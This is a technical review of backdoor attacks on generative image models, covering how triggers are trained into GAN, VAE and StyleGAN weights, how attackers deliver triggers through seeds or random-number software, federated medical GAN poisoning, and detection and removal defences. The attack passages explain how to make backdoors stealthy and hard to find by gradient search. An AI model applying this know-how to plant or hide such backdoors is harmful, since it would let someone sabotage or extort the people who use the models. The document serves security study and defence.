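Suppose a data-poisoning attacker adds p target images to a training set of n normal ones. A GAN learns to imitate its training set as a whole, so a share p/(p + n) of its ordinary output should be target images. Nothing would connect those images to a trigger, because a GAN's training images are not paired with noise vectors. A detector's training images are paired with annotations, which an attacker can falsify.

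In Rawat and colleagues' experiments, the generator reproduced target images reasonably well only when they made up at least 10% of the training set. Training also became unstable. At 10%, a user who generated 50 images would have a 99.5% chance of seeing at least one target image, so the attack is not stealthy.

An attacker who supplies the finished model can use a much simpler method, adding a branch that checks whether z is a trigger and, if so, passes it to a second generator that outputs the target. This achieves both goals perfectly and requires only a trained generator, but the branch is obvious to anyone who inspects the model's structure. A customer who uses the generator through an online service can't see the structure and would have practically no chance of noticing.

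### Three ways to train the backdoor into the weights

To avoid a visible branch, Rawat and colleagues train the generator itself on a combined loss:

L = L_stealth + λ · L_fidelity

With one trigger z_t and one target image x_t, the fidelity term is ‖G*(z_t) − x_t‖², the squared difference between the output and the target. The coefficient λ balances this term against the stealth term. The paper describes three methods, which differ in the stealth term and in which of the generator's weights change.

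*TrAIL* (training with adversarial loss) trains the generator from scratch. Its stealth term is the usual loss for the type of generator being trained, so in a GAN the discriminator still scores the normal images. The attacker needs the full training data, the training algorithm and the skill to train a generative model.

*ReD* (retraining with distillation) starts from a copy of an honest generator G. Its stealth term is

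E ‖G*(Z) − G(Z)‖²

which is the average squared difference between the two generators' outputs for the same ordinary noise. The attacker needs no training images, because G supplies the correct output for as many noise vectors as the attacker cares to draw.

*ReX* (retraining with expansion) uses the same loss but leaves all of G's original weights unchanged. The attacker adds new units to several consecutive layers and trains only those. The new units receive the same input as the old ones, but the two groups stay separate until the last expanded layer, which adds their contributions. The new units should contribute almost nothing on ordinary noise, but on the trigger they should supply the difference between the target and the image G would otherwise have generated.

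A trigger that looks like any other noise vector can still be easy for a network to recognise, and a single unit can be enough. A vector of 100 standard normal values has a length of about 10. Suppose a new unit measures how far z extends in the direction of the trigger, subtracts 6 and outputs zero if the result is negative. For an ordinary vector, the measured value is a standard normal number, which exceeds 6 about once in a billion draws. For the trigger it is about 10, so the unit outputs about 4. Trained units may not work exactly this way.

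### Results on small images

Rawat and colleagues attacked two convolutional GANs, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, and the decoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE) for MNIST. All three take 100 noise values as input. The triggers were vectors drawn at random from a normal distribution, the target image was an icon of a devil's face, and λ was 1. They also ran Salem and colleagues' two-discriminator attack (BAAAN) on the GANs.

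In the table below, *target distortion* is the squared difference between the triggered output and the target, summed over all pixels. *Expected distortion* is the average squared difference between the backdoored and honest generators' outputs on ordinary noise. It applies only to the two methods that start from an honest generator.

| Generator | Attack | Target distortion | FID | Expected distortion |
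|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, MNIST | None | – | 7.676 | – |
| | BAAAN | 0.143 | 9.712 | – |
| | TrAIL | 0.156 | 7.878 | – |
| | ReD | 0.008 | 7.040 | 0.110 |
| | ReX | 0.407 | 6.984 | 0.005 |
| VAE, MNIST | None | – | 35.773 | – |
| | TrAIL | 1.996 | 36.377 | – |
| | ReD | 0.042 | 36.466 | 2.055 |
| | ReX | 0.509 | 35.776 | 0.0001 |
| GAN, CIFAR-10 | None | – | 51.425 | – |
| | BAAAN | 1.023 | 54.311 | – |
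| | TrAIL | 2.261 | 53.561 | – |
| | ReD | 0.0029 | 51.524 | 1.313 |
| | ReX | 0.0030 | 51.625 | 0.0028 |

Every attack reproduced the devil image almost exactly. Even the VAE's target distortion of 1.996 is a mean squared error of only about 0.0025 over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

Stealth was also good, although FID is an imprecise measure of it. ReX lowered the FID of the MNIST GAN by 0.7, but the expected distortion shows that its ordinary images were nearly identical to those from the generator without the backdoor. (Another table in the paper gives this distortion as 0.084 instead of 0.005, but even 0.084 is very small.) The backdoor is unlikely to have improved the images, so an FID difference of 0.7 in these tests is probably noise.

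BAAAN's FID increases of 2.0 on MNIST and 2.9 on CIFAR-10 are larger than that. The MNIST increase is 27%, although Rawat and colleagues call BAAAN's results only marginally poorer. Salem and colleagues reported an increase of 0.8% for a different GAN and a different target. BAAAN has no equivalent of λ, so the attacker cannot directly trade fidelity against stealth.

Rawat and colleagues varied λ from 0.001 to 1,000 and found that any value between 1 and 100 gave an effective attack. Larger values reproduced the target more exactly but disturbed ordinary images more. They attribute the wide effective range to the GANs' size, more than 2.3 million weights, though the attack also worked on the VAE, which has only 195,000.

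They also tested two unusual triggers, a vector of 100 zeros and one in which every value was 100. ReD and ReX worked with both. With the all-zero vector, TrAIL ruined the MNIST generator, raising its FID to 277.5, and failed to reproduce the target on CIFAR-10, where the target distortion was 256.8. The paper reports poor fidelity for TrAIL with both vectors, but its figures for the all-100 vector are much better, with target distortions of 1.7 and 4.5 and no worsening of FID.

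### Whole distributions as triggers and targets

A trigger can also be a rule that many vectors satisfy. In one experiment, every vector whose first 50 values were zero was a trigger, while the other 50 values varied freely. This set is infinite but has zero probability under normal sampling, as Proposition 1 requires. ReD produced the devil with an average target distortion of 7.8, and ReX produced it with 22.7. Both distortions are larger than with a single trigger, but still small for a whole image.

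Rawat and colleagues then replaced the devil image with a distribution of pictures showing clothing on a white background. They first trained a separate GAN to generate such pictures from 50 noise values. During the attack, they fed the last 50 values of each triggered vector to this GAN and trained the backdoored generator to output the same picture. The backdoored MNIST generator produced digits from ordinary noise and clothing from triggered noise.

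ReD's clothing images had an FID of 0.97 and ReX's 3.67, compared with 0.41 for the GAN that supplied the targets. ReX changed the digits less, with an expected distortion of 0.9 compared with 17.3 for ReD. ReX's original weights can't change, so the added units have to learn the difference between a digit and a piece of clothing for every trigger. Rawat and colleagues suspect this made its clothing worse.

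Rawat and colleagues also used these methods on sound, making a generator of one-second piano excerpts produce a drum sound for ten chosen vectors. ReD and ReX reproduced the drum about equally well, but ReD had an expected distortion of 3,028.9 and ReX only 1.4. Keeping the original weights fixed, as ReX does, therefore made the attack much stealthier in this model.

### A stop sign from a face generator

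Rawat and colleagues also attacked StyleGAN, which many users download because it takes so long to train. It generates 1,024-by-1,024-pixel images of faces from 512 noise values and has 26.2 million weights.

StyleGAN consists of a mapping network and a synthesis network. The mapping network turns the noise vector into a second vector of 512 values, called w. The software then copies w to 18 places in the synthesis network, which generates the face. Earlier research had found that the synthesis network can generate many things other than faces if it receives 18 different vectors instead of 18 copies of w.

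Rawat and colleagues used this in two steps. They first searched for 18 vectors that make the synthesis network draw a photograph of a stop sign. The resulting image was clearly a stop sign, with visible flaws in the middle of the sign and at the bottom of the background. They then replaced the copying step with a layer of trained connections from the 512 values of w to all 18 × 512 = 9,216 inputs of the synthesis network. They trained this layer to keep copying w for ordinary noise and to output the stop-sign vectors for the trigger.

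The new layer adds about 4.7 million connections (512 × 9,216), making the model 18% larger. Rawat and colleagues consider this increase substantial but not large enough to arouse immediate suspicion. The whole attack took less than a day on one Tesla V100, a data-centre graphics card. The triggered output was as good as the stop sign from the first step, so adding the backdoor did not reduce quality any further.

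To measure stealth, the researchers compared 10,000 faces that the backdoored model generated without the trigger with those from the original StyleGAN. Pixel values differed by just over 2% on average. A viewer would probably not notice this without seeing the original faces, but someone who had the original model could easily find the change by giving both models the same noise.

### Who supplies the trigger?

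All these results assume that somebody feeds the trigger to the generator. Rawat and colleagues distinguish attackers who control the whole noise vector, those who control some of its values, those who control or know the random seed, and those who know only that the victim uses the generator.

The most direct way to trigger the backdoor is to control the input. An insider who runs the generator can supply any vector, as can a customer of an online service that accepts noise vectors. The customer would get the target image on their own screen, which is useful mainly for embarrassing the service. The insider can do more, such as filling a supposedly unbiased dataset with biased images. The insider could perhaps tamper with the dataset directly, but the backdoor lets the bad images come from the approved generator. The attacker may need to control only part of the vector, 50 values for the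 rule-based trigger above and one for Salem and colleagues' trigger.

An attacker who knows the victim's random seed doesn't have to alter the input. Computers usually produce "random" numbers with a formula, and the starting number, or seed, determines the entire sequence. If the attacker knows that the victim's program will start from seed 42, they can work out the 1,000th noise vector in advance and train the generator to treat it as the trigger. Rawat and colleagues suggest that the attacker publish the model with example code that sets the seed, as StyleGAN's example code does. The method works only with triggers that normal sampling can produce, so a trigger containing the value −100 would not work.

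The attacker also has to choose where in the sequence to put the trigger. If it comes early, the first people to try the example code will see the target image and report it, but if it comes late, many victims will stop before reaching it or will have changed the seed.

An attacker can sometimes recover a user's seed from an image. *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025) describes a program that finds the seed of a Stable Diffusion image by trying all 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possibilities. It succeeded on all 50 test images, taking about 140 minutes for each. With a backdoored GAN, however, the attacker would usually learn the seed too late to use it, because the trigger has to be fixed before the model is released. The seed would help only if the owner kept using it and later accepted an updated model from the attacker.

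Because the number of seeds is small, we can also roughly estimate the risk that the owner sets off the backdoor by accident. If the trigger is the first vector that one particular 32-bit seed produces, and the owner makes a million images with a new random seed for each, the chance of hitting the trigger is about 1 in 4,300. If the owner's service lets users enter a seed, a user who knows the right one can produce the target at will.

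An attacker could also tamper with the software that produces the random numbers. *DiffusionHijack* (2026) argues that whoever controls this software can dictate a diffusion model's images without changing the model file. The same tampering could deliver a trigger to a GAN. Without a backdoor, chosen noise would not normally make a face generator draw a stop sign, so the backdoor would widen the range of images the attacker could get. But the attacker would have to compromise both the model and the random number software, which is much harder than compromising either alone.

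### Does a backdoor that nobody activates do harm?

Rawat and colleagues argue that a backdoor harms the generator's owner even if nobody supplies the trigger. They expect that a chief compliance officer who learned that a generator could produce offensive or illegal images would immediately shut it down and order a review of everything made with it. A company that had used the generator to produce extra training data might have to guarantee that none of the generated images was a target image. If it couldn't, it might have to scrap the products built on that data and notify its customers.

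The first part of this argument is convincing. A known backdoor is a good reason to distrust everything else from the same supplier, even if its trigger is very unlikely to occur. If the target is an illegal picture, the company also holds a file from which anyone who knows the trigger vector can extract that picture.

The second part is weaker because of Proposition 1. If the target images are unlike the normal ones, a stealthy backdoor has a trigger that normal sampling practically never produces. A company that drew its own noise can therefore be almost certain that no target image got into its data. Once it knows the trigger or the target, it can also check its saved images or seeds. Targets that overlap with the normal images are a more serious problem, because nobody can recognise a biased dataset by looking at one image at a time.

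The ability to produce a bad output is also too broad a test for a backdoor, because even an unmodified StyleGAN can draw a stop sign if someone sets its 18 internal vectors separately. The attack depends on this ability. A backdoor makes the unwanted picture easier to get, since one ordinary noise vector is enough to produce it.

Some hidden outputs serve a legitimate purpose. *Protecting Intellectual Property of Generative Adversarial Networks from Ambiguity Attack* (2021) trains a generator to add a watermark to its image when certain values in the noise vector equal a fixed constant. The owner can then prove that a stolen copy is theirs. The training loss adds a term weighted by λ, much like the one in Rawat and colleagues' attack. *Copyright Protection in Generative AI* (2024), a survey, describes this kind of watermarking as an application of the backdoor technique.

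Rawat and colleagues predict the compliance officer's reaction but give no actual case. Someone also has to tell the owner about the backdoor before it can damage the company's reputation. That person is most likely the attacker, who would have to reveal the trigger to prove the claim. The argument therefore fits sabotage or extortion best. For most other purposes, the attacker still needs a way to get the trigger into the generator.

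### Poisoned images in a shared medical GAN

Data poisoning can still damage a GAN when several organisations train it together. Jin and Li (2022) studied this in *Backdoor Attack is A Devil in Federated GAN-based Medical Image Synthesis*. They used *federated learning*, in which hospitals jointly train a model without sharing patients' images. Each hospital trains its own generator and discriminator but sends only the generator's weights to a central server, which averages the hospitals' weights and sends the result back.

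The experiment simulated four hospitals, each with 1,000 photographs from a skin cancer dataset. One malicious hospital followed the training procedure correctly but pasted the same 16-by-16-pixel patch of random colours in the bottom right corner of all its photographs. The patch covered 0.39% of each image.

After 200 rounds of training, the shared generator produced useless images, with an FID of 393.86 compared with 121.76 without the attack. This happened because the malicious hospital's discriminator could tell real images from generated ones almost perfectly using one corner, where all its real images had the patch and the generated ones did not.

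A discriminator that is nearly always right gives the generator little to learn from. The generator tries to lower log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's score for its image. The gradient of this expression with respect to the discriminator's output before the sigmoid has magnitude D, so if D falls from 0.5 to 0.001, the generator's training signal becomes 500 times weaker. The malicious hospital's generator therefore failed to improve, and averaging spread its bad weights to the other three.

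Jin and Li call this a backdoor attack because it uses the patch from attacks on classifiers, but there is no hidden behaviour for a trigger to activate. The generator fails on all noise, nobody uses the patch after training, and anyone can see the damage. The attack sabotages training, which is much easier for a data-poisoning attacker than planting a working backdoor.

The failure also made the malicious hospital easy to identify. In one defence, the server collects each hospital's generator loss and looks for outliers after the first ten rounds. Each time it flags a hospital, it multiplies that hospital's weight in the average by 0.9 the first time, 0.9² the second, and so on. After ten flags, the weight is 0.9⁵⁵, or 0.3%, of its original value. This defence alone brought the FID back to 131.72.

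A second defence replaces the GAN's loss with the Wasserstein loss, which still gives the generator a useful signal when the discriminator is nearly always right. It lowered the FID to 110.40, but the patch was then visible in some of the generated images. Both defences together gave an FID of 102.53 and removed the patch. This FID is better than that of the original GAN without an attack, probably because the Wasserstein loss is better in general. Testing the Wasserstein loss without an attack would show how much damage remained.

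*Backdoor Attack and Defense in Federated Generative Adversarial Network-based Medical Image Synthesis* (2022) covers the same subject.

### A weak effect in VagueGAN

In *VagueGAN*, Faisal and Jhuma (2025) claim to hide a backdoor in images that look better than normal ones. Their generator takes a picture as well as noise, so the trigger can be in the picture. A third network, PoisonerNet, adds a faint pattern to the training picture in 30% of training steps. The pattern can change a pixel by at most 0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 10 of 256 brightness levels.

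Faisal and Jhuma tested the backdoor by putting a small square in the corner of the input picture and measuring how much the same area of the output changed. The average change was 0.0236, or about 3 brightness levels. They take this as proof of a small but consistent backdoor.

The result doesn't support that conclusion. A generator that takes a picture as input would probably show some trace of a square in the output even without a backdoor, and the paper gives no figure for a generator trained without PoisonerNet. The square also differs from the faint, image-wide patterns used in training, so the training didn't specifically teach the generator to treat it as a trigger.

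The evidence for stealth has a similar problem. A detection method that flagged the most unusual 10% of training samples had a precision of 0.30 and found 10.5% of the poisoned samples. Since 30% of the samples were poisoned, flagging 10% at random would give almost the same figures. The method therefore performed about as well as chance, but this may be because the pattern had so little effect.

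Faisal and Jhuma also report that the poisoning carries over to Stable Diffusion. They used edges extracted from the GAN's output to guide the diffusion model. However, they used one edge detector for the clean images and another for the poisoned images, so the differences between the final pictures could come from the edge detectors. The paper is also unclear about its data, since one part describes training on a single picture and another names CelebA and CIFAR-10. On this evidence, *VagueGAN* adds little to what Salem and colleagues and Rawat and colleagues had already shown.

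### From GANs to diffusion models

Much of the attention has since moved to diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of their safety, treats backdoors as an established threat. Many of these models also take a class label or a text prompt, which is a more convenient place for the trigger than the noise. In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023), for example, a model that draws the digits 0 to 9 on request has an extra class, "10", that makes it draw a 7 with a square in the corner. Anyone who can choose the label can activate that backdoor, without access to the noise or the seed.

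In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), the attacker instead adds a trigger inside Stable Diffusion while it generates training images for a classifier. Training on these images gives the classifier a backdoor.

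## Finding a backdoor in a generator

A company that buys a classifier can test it on its own labelled images and count the mistakes. It can't test a generator this way, because the inputs have no labels and the output images have no correct versions to compare them with. A generator also gives no confidence scores to check. FID doesn't help much either, because a good attack hardly changes it.

The defender can still examine the model and its output. Rawat and colleagues assume a defender who has the model's full architecture and weights and can run it as often as they like. The defender may have some of the training images and some idea of what the attacker's target looks like, but knows nothing about the trigger and can't train a generator from scratch.

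### Why a backdoor leaks

Planting a backdoor also changes what the generator produces from noise vectors close to the trigger. Rawat and colleagues' Proposition 2 turns this into a guarantee under four conditions:

- The trigger z\* lies within the range of normal sampling.
- Every target image differs from every normal image by at least some distance ε > 0.
- The generator G\* is continuous, so a small enough change in the noise causes only a small change in the image.
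- G\* produces a target image from the trigger.

The chance of seeing an abnormal image by ordinary sampling is then above zero:

P(G\*(Z) ∉ S) > 0

Here Z is an ordinary noise vector and S is the set of normal images. Because the generator is continuous, every vector in some neighbourhood of the trigger produces an image less than ε away from the target, and none of those images can be normal. The trigger itself has zero probability under a Gaussian distribution, as Proposition 1 requires, but the neighbourhood has positive probability, so Z has a nonzero chance of producing an image outside S.

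The guarantee doesn't specify how large the chance is. In Rawat and colleagues' example, the noise has d values, the trigger's values are all positive, and the leak is so wide that every vector with only positive values gives an abnormal image. Each noise value is positive half the time, so the chance of an abnormal image is 2^−d. For d = 128, a common choice, that is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. A defender who checked a billion images per second would need around 10²² years to expect one abnormal image.

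The chance of sampling an abnormal image depends on how the network recognises its trigger. Suppose it uses a single unit that responds to about one ordinary vector in a billion. A million samples would then have a 0.1% chance of including an abnormal image, which is still low but far higher than in the first example.

The attacker can shrink the region around the trigger that produces abnormal images by making the output change abruptly there. If the image changes by at most L for each unit of change in the noise, every vector within ε/L of the trigger gives an abnormal image, so a larger L allows a smaller region. Rawat and colleagues found such abrupt changes in their backdoored MNIST and StyleGAN generators. Moving away from the trigger quickly replaced the devil or the stop sign with an ordinary digit or face.

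An attacker can also choose a trigger that normal sampling practically never produces, as Salem and colleagues did with −100, but a defender who sees the input can easily filter it out. Checking the vector's length, normally about 10, would also catch the all-zero trigger. Any such filter has to run just before the generator, because an insider could alter the noise after an earlier check. No such filter can catch a trigger drawn at random from the normal distribution.

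A supplier might instead tell users to draw noise from an unusual distribution. Rawat and colleagues treat this as a warning sign, especially if the distribution is a mixture of many normal distributions. Such a mixture can have gaps, and a trigger inside a gap would not meet the first condition of Proposition 2.

### A million samples

Rawat and colleagues tested two ways to look for the devil's face they had hidden in their small generators. In the first, they generated a million images from each generator and recorded the smallest squared distance between any image and the devil's face. In the second, they used gradients to search for a noise vector that produces the face. BAAAN is Salem and colleagues' two-discriminator attack, TrAIL trains a backdoored generator from scratch, ReD retrains a clean generator, and ReX adds new units to a clean generator.

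| Generator | Attack | Closest of a million samples | Closest found by gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, MNIST | None | 1,820.4 | 820.64 |
| | BAAAN | 1,824.3 | 0.0814 |
| | TrAIL | 882.0 | 0.0983 |
| | ReD | 1,814.1 | 0.0021 |
| | ReX | 1,814.1 | 815.51 |
| VAE, MNIST | None | 1,756.9 | 961.12 |
| | TrAIL | 1,792.2 | 0.3733 |
| | ReD | 1,760.0 | 0.0274 |
| | ReX | 1,756.9 | 0.0238 |
| GAN, CIFAR-10 | None | 1,078.2 | 263.19 |
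| | BAAAN | 337.3 | 0.2179 |
| | TrAIL | 857.1 | 0.5112 |
| | ReD | 1,069.1 | 0.0024 |
| | ReX | 1,078.2 | 362.50 |

In eight of the eleven backdoored generators, a million samples came about as close to the devil as samples from the clean generator. The exceptions were TrAIL on both GANs and BAAAN on CIFAR-10, but Rawat and colleagues report that no sample resembled the devil even there. To recognize a distance of 882 as suspicious, a defender would have to know that a clean generator gets no closer than about 1,820, and a defender who had a clean generator would not need the suspect one.

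This test also assumes that the defender has a copy of the target. Without one, a defender can look at the samples that differ most from the training images, or cluster the samples and inspect those farthest from any cluster's centre. An odd image isn't proof of a backdoor, because clean generators sometimes produce malformed images too.

Finding a backdoor through a generator's output also requires someone to look at the images. *Augmentation Backdoors* (2022) describes a GAN that produces extra training images for a classifier and adds a trigger to some of them, which gives the classifier a backdoor. The trigger is in the GAN's ordinary output, so inspecting the images could reveal it. But the images usually go straight into training, and a user who isn't already suspicious is unlikely to check them.

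### Searching for a known target

The gradient search starts from a random noise vector z and adjusts it step by step to minimise

‖G\*(z) − x_t‖²

where x_t is the suspected target. Rawat and colleagues ran it from five random starting points for each generator. Where they had results for several triggers, they reported the one that was hardest to find.

The search found the devil in nine of the eleven backdoored generators. In the MNIST GAN with the ReD backdoor, it came within a distance of 0.0021 of the devil, compared with 820.64 in the clean GAN. According to the reported figures, the vector it found in each of the nine cases reproduced the devil more closely than the attacker's trigger did. A defender therefore doesn't have to recover the exact trigger.

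The search failed only on the two GANs backdoored with ReX. Both can produce the devil, because the attacker's trigger gives an output at a distance below 0.5 from it. On CIFAR-10, the search ended farther from the devil in the ReX GAN than in the clean one.

Rawat and colleagues suspect the separation between old and new units leaves the search with almost no gradient to follow. On ordinary noise, the new units contribute almost nothing, so small changes to the noise affect the image mainly through the original weights. The search then ends at the most devil-like picture the clean generator could have made. The MNIST result fits this explanation, since 815.51 is almost the same as the clean GAN's 820.64. The search did work against ReX in the variational autoencoder (VAE), which is much smaller. Rawat and colleagues think the distance there changes more smoothly with the noise.

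They also devised a better search for ReX. It looks for the noise vector that makes the new units contribute the most. The defender doesn't need the target but has to know which units the attacker added.

The defender has to guess the target in the ordinary search. A company worried about a particular offensive symbol can search for that symbol, but it can't try every picture that might embarrass it. Rawat and colleagues suggest searching instead for outputs far from the average training image or from typical generated images, but they give no results for this version. Without a definite target, the search could easily end at a meaningless picture that a generator without a backdoor would also produce from extreme noise.

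The defender also has to limit the search to ordinary noise vectors. Searching over StyleGAN's 18 internal vectors would make every copy look suspicious, because even a clean copy can produce a stop sign from some choice of those vectors.

### Reading the model

Rawat and colleagues list several warning signs that a defender can find without running the generator. A separate path through the network may handle triggered inputs. Very large bias values may indicate a trigger far outside the normal range. The model may have many more weights than published generators for similar tasks. It may also contain layers that do nothing useful, such as one that takes an exponential and then its logarithm, which an attacker could add to disrupt gradients and defeat a gradient search.

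ReX left a visible pattern in the small GANs. The old and new units don't exchange information in the middle layers, so the weight matrix of such a layer has the form

[ W 0 ]
[ 0 W\* ]

where W holds the original weights and W\* the added ones. Rawat and colleagues doubled the size of each layer, so half of the entries in such a matrix are zero. A defender who notices the two blocks can also tell the two groups of units apart, which is the information that the improved search needs.

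In StyleGAN, the attack adds only one layer, and its weights look normal. Comparing the model with the published StyleGAN would reveal trained weights where the original only copies a vector, although it wouldn't show what they are for. Rawat and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic about well-known models when they conclude that searching for the target seems to be the only way to find this backdoor.

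Other checks require running the model. A defender can feed it many ordinary noise vectors and look for "sleeper" neurons that never activate, since these may respond only to a trigger. Gradients that vanish, explode or vary at random may mean someone has tried to block a search. If tiny random changes to the weights or the noise drastically alter the image, the attacker may have forced the network to fit an unnatural target. Rawat and colleagues don't report detection rates for any of these checks.

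### A branch that no query can find

All of these model checks are impossible if the generator runs on someone else's server. Its owner could then use the simplest attack of all, a hidden branch:

G\*(z) = G_target(z) if z is a trigger, and G(z) otherwise

G is a clean generator and G_target produces the attacker's images. For every vector that is not a trigger, the customer gets exactly the image that G would have returned. Even a billion queries with ordinary noise would return only normal images, with no distortion for any statistical test to detect.

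Proposition 2 doesn't apply here because the function isn't continuous. The output jumps from a normal image to the target only at the trigger, so the outputs at neighbouring vectors show no sign of the target. A gradient search also fails because the output doesn't get closer to the target as z approaches the trigger. If the trigger is one random vector, only someone who already knows it has a realistic chance of activating the branch.

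The branch stands out in the model file because an ordinary generator doesn't compare its input with a stored list or switch between two networks.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can also try to clean a suspicious generator without knowing whether it has a backdoor. Rawat and colleagues tried two methods on the backdoored MNIST GANs.

They adapted pruning from the fine-pruning defence for classifiers. They ran 10,000 ordinary noise vectors through each GAN, measured the average activity of each neuron in the first dense layer, and switched off the least active ones. With half the neurons off, ordinary digits changed little. In the GAN with ReX, the trigger now produced a digit. With TrAIL and ReD, it produced a distorted devil, and distortion may not be enough protection if the target is an illegal picture. With BAAAN, pruning barely changed the devil.

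The other method, distillation, trains a new generator to copy the suspicious one on ordinary noise. It uses the same loss that ReD uses to keep its ordinary images normal, but without the term that trains the generator to produce the target. The new generator almost never receives the trigger during training, so it isn't trained to copy the old one's response to it.

| Attack | Distance from the devil after distillation | Change in ordinary images |
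|---|---|---|
| TrAIL | 979.8 | 12.2 |
| BAAAN | 1,417.7 | 14.4 |
| ReD | 2,304.1 | 17.5 |
| ReX | 2,314.3 | 24.1 |

The clean GAN is the baseline for the middle column. None of its million digits came closer to the devil than 1,820, so the results for ReD and ReX are within the range of ordinary digits. The results for TrAIL and BAAAN are closer to the devil than any of the clean GAN's digits, which suggests that some trace of it survived. Rawat and colleagues also found these two attacks the hardest to remove, and describe the method as moderately successful.

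Distillation changed ordinary images much more than the attacks had. ReD had changed them by 0.11 on this measure, while distilling the generator changed them by 17.5. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, the changes in the table correspond to a typical error of 6% to 9% of the brightness range. Rawat and colleagues don't report FID for the cleaned generators, so the loss of quality is hard to judge.

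Distilling StyleGAN is also expensive because it means training more than 26 million weights, and a company that can afford this may not need to download a generator. A cheaper option is to continue training the suspicious generator on its own ordinary outputs, which may remove its response to the trigger. Neither method can remove a bias that already affects ordinary images, because the new generator would copy it.

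### Combining the checks

No single check found every attack, so Rawat and colleagues recommend using several together.

| Attack | Inspecting the architecture and weights | Sampling | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden branch | Finds it | Fails | Fails |
| Target images added to the training data | Fails | Finds it | Finds it |
| BAAAN, TrAIL, ReD | Fails | Fails | Finds them if the defender knows the target |
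| ReX | Finds it with expertise, but less clearly in StyleGAN | Fails | Fails on the GANs, works on the VAE |

They still recommend generating many images and inspecting the unusual ones, even though a million samples revealed nothing in their own tests. Sampling takes little compute, and it catches carelessly designed attacks.

They also advise securing the software that produces the random numbers. *DiffusionHijack* points out that checks on the model's weights are unlikely to reveal an attack on that software.

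### Defences since 2022

Defences designed for GANs, VAEs and image-to-image networks are still scarce. Someone who receives a denoising network can test it by adding noise to clean photographs and comparing the network's output with the originals. But those photographs don't contain the trigger, so the test shows only that the network works normally when the trigger is absent.

Jiang and colleagues point out that several well-known defences for classifiers do not apply directly to such networks. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for a trigger for each class, but a denoiser has no classes. They also tried reducing the number of brightness levels in the input, which might have erased their faint trigger, but the backdoor remained effective.

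*Backdoor Attack and Defense in Federated Generative Adversarial Network-based Medical Image Synthesis* develops a defence for GANs that several hospitals train together. The server looks for hospitals with unusual generator losses using an *isolation forest*, which repeatedly splits the losses at random points and counts the splits needed to separate each one from the rest. If four hospitals have losses of 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 and 4.00, a random split between the lowest and the highest isolates the last hospital about 97% of the time. The server takes no action if the isolation forest flags half of the hospitals or more.

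The study adds chest X-rays to the skin photographs and tests patches of up to 64 by 64 pixels. It reports that, with the defence, the generated images are again good enough to help train diagnostic models. However, a hospital that managed to plant a hidden backdoor could keep its generator loss normal, so the server would not flag it.

Most newer detection methods target diffusion models. *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey, notes that detection methods based on labelled data are unusable there too. In the attacks it covers, the trigger is a pattern δ added to all of the starting noise. The backdoored model has to carry part of this pattern from one denoising step to the next, and a defender can search for a pattern that behaves this way by minimising

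E ‖ε_θ(x_t, t) − λ_t δ‖²

Here ε_θ is the noise that the model predicts at step t after starting with the pattern, and λ_t is the share of the pattern that should remain in that prediction. *PureDiffusion* (2024) applies this to randomly chosen steps and backpropagates through all the earlier ones, so that the recovered pattern has to persist throughout. Unlike Rawat and colleagues' search, this method doesn't need the target.

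The defender then adds the recovered pattern to many random noise inputs and examines the generated images. A clean model should still produce varied images, while a backdoored one keeps returning the target. *Elijah* (2023) measures how uniform the images are and how much neighbouring pixels differ, and passes both figures to a classifier trained on clean and backdoored models. *Diff-Cleanse* (2024) measures how much the pattern reduces variety. Its search also avoids patterns that lead to a black image or random noise, since a clean model can have such patterns too.

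An attacker can defeat a test of variety by planting several targets. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) therefore examines both the recovered trigger and the images, and flags the model if either looks suspicious. An attacker can also run the same search and use the recovered trigger to strengthen the backdoor.

These searches don't transfer directly to GANs, because a GAN produces its image in one pass, without a series of steps through which a pattern could persist. Checking whether the outputs vary might still work for some triggers. In Rawat and colleagues' experiment, setting 50 noise values to zero produced the devil whatever the other 50 values were. A defender could look for settings of some noise values that make all the outputs alike, without knowing the target. This test would fail if the trigger is a single complete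 vector, because no values are left to vary.
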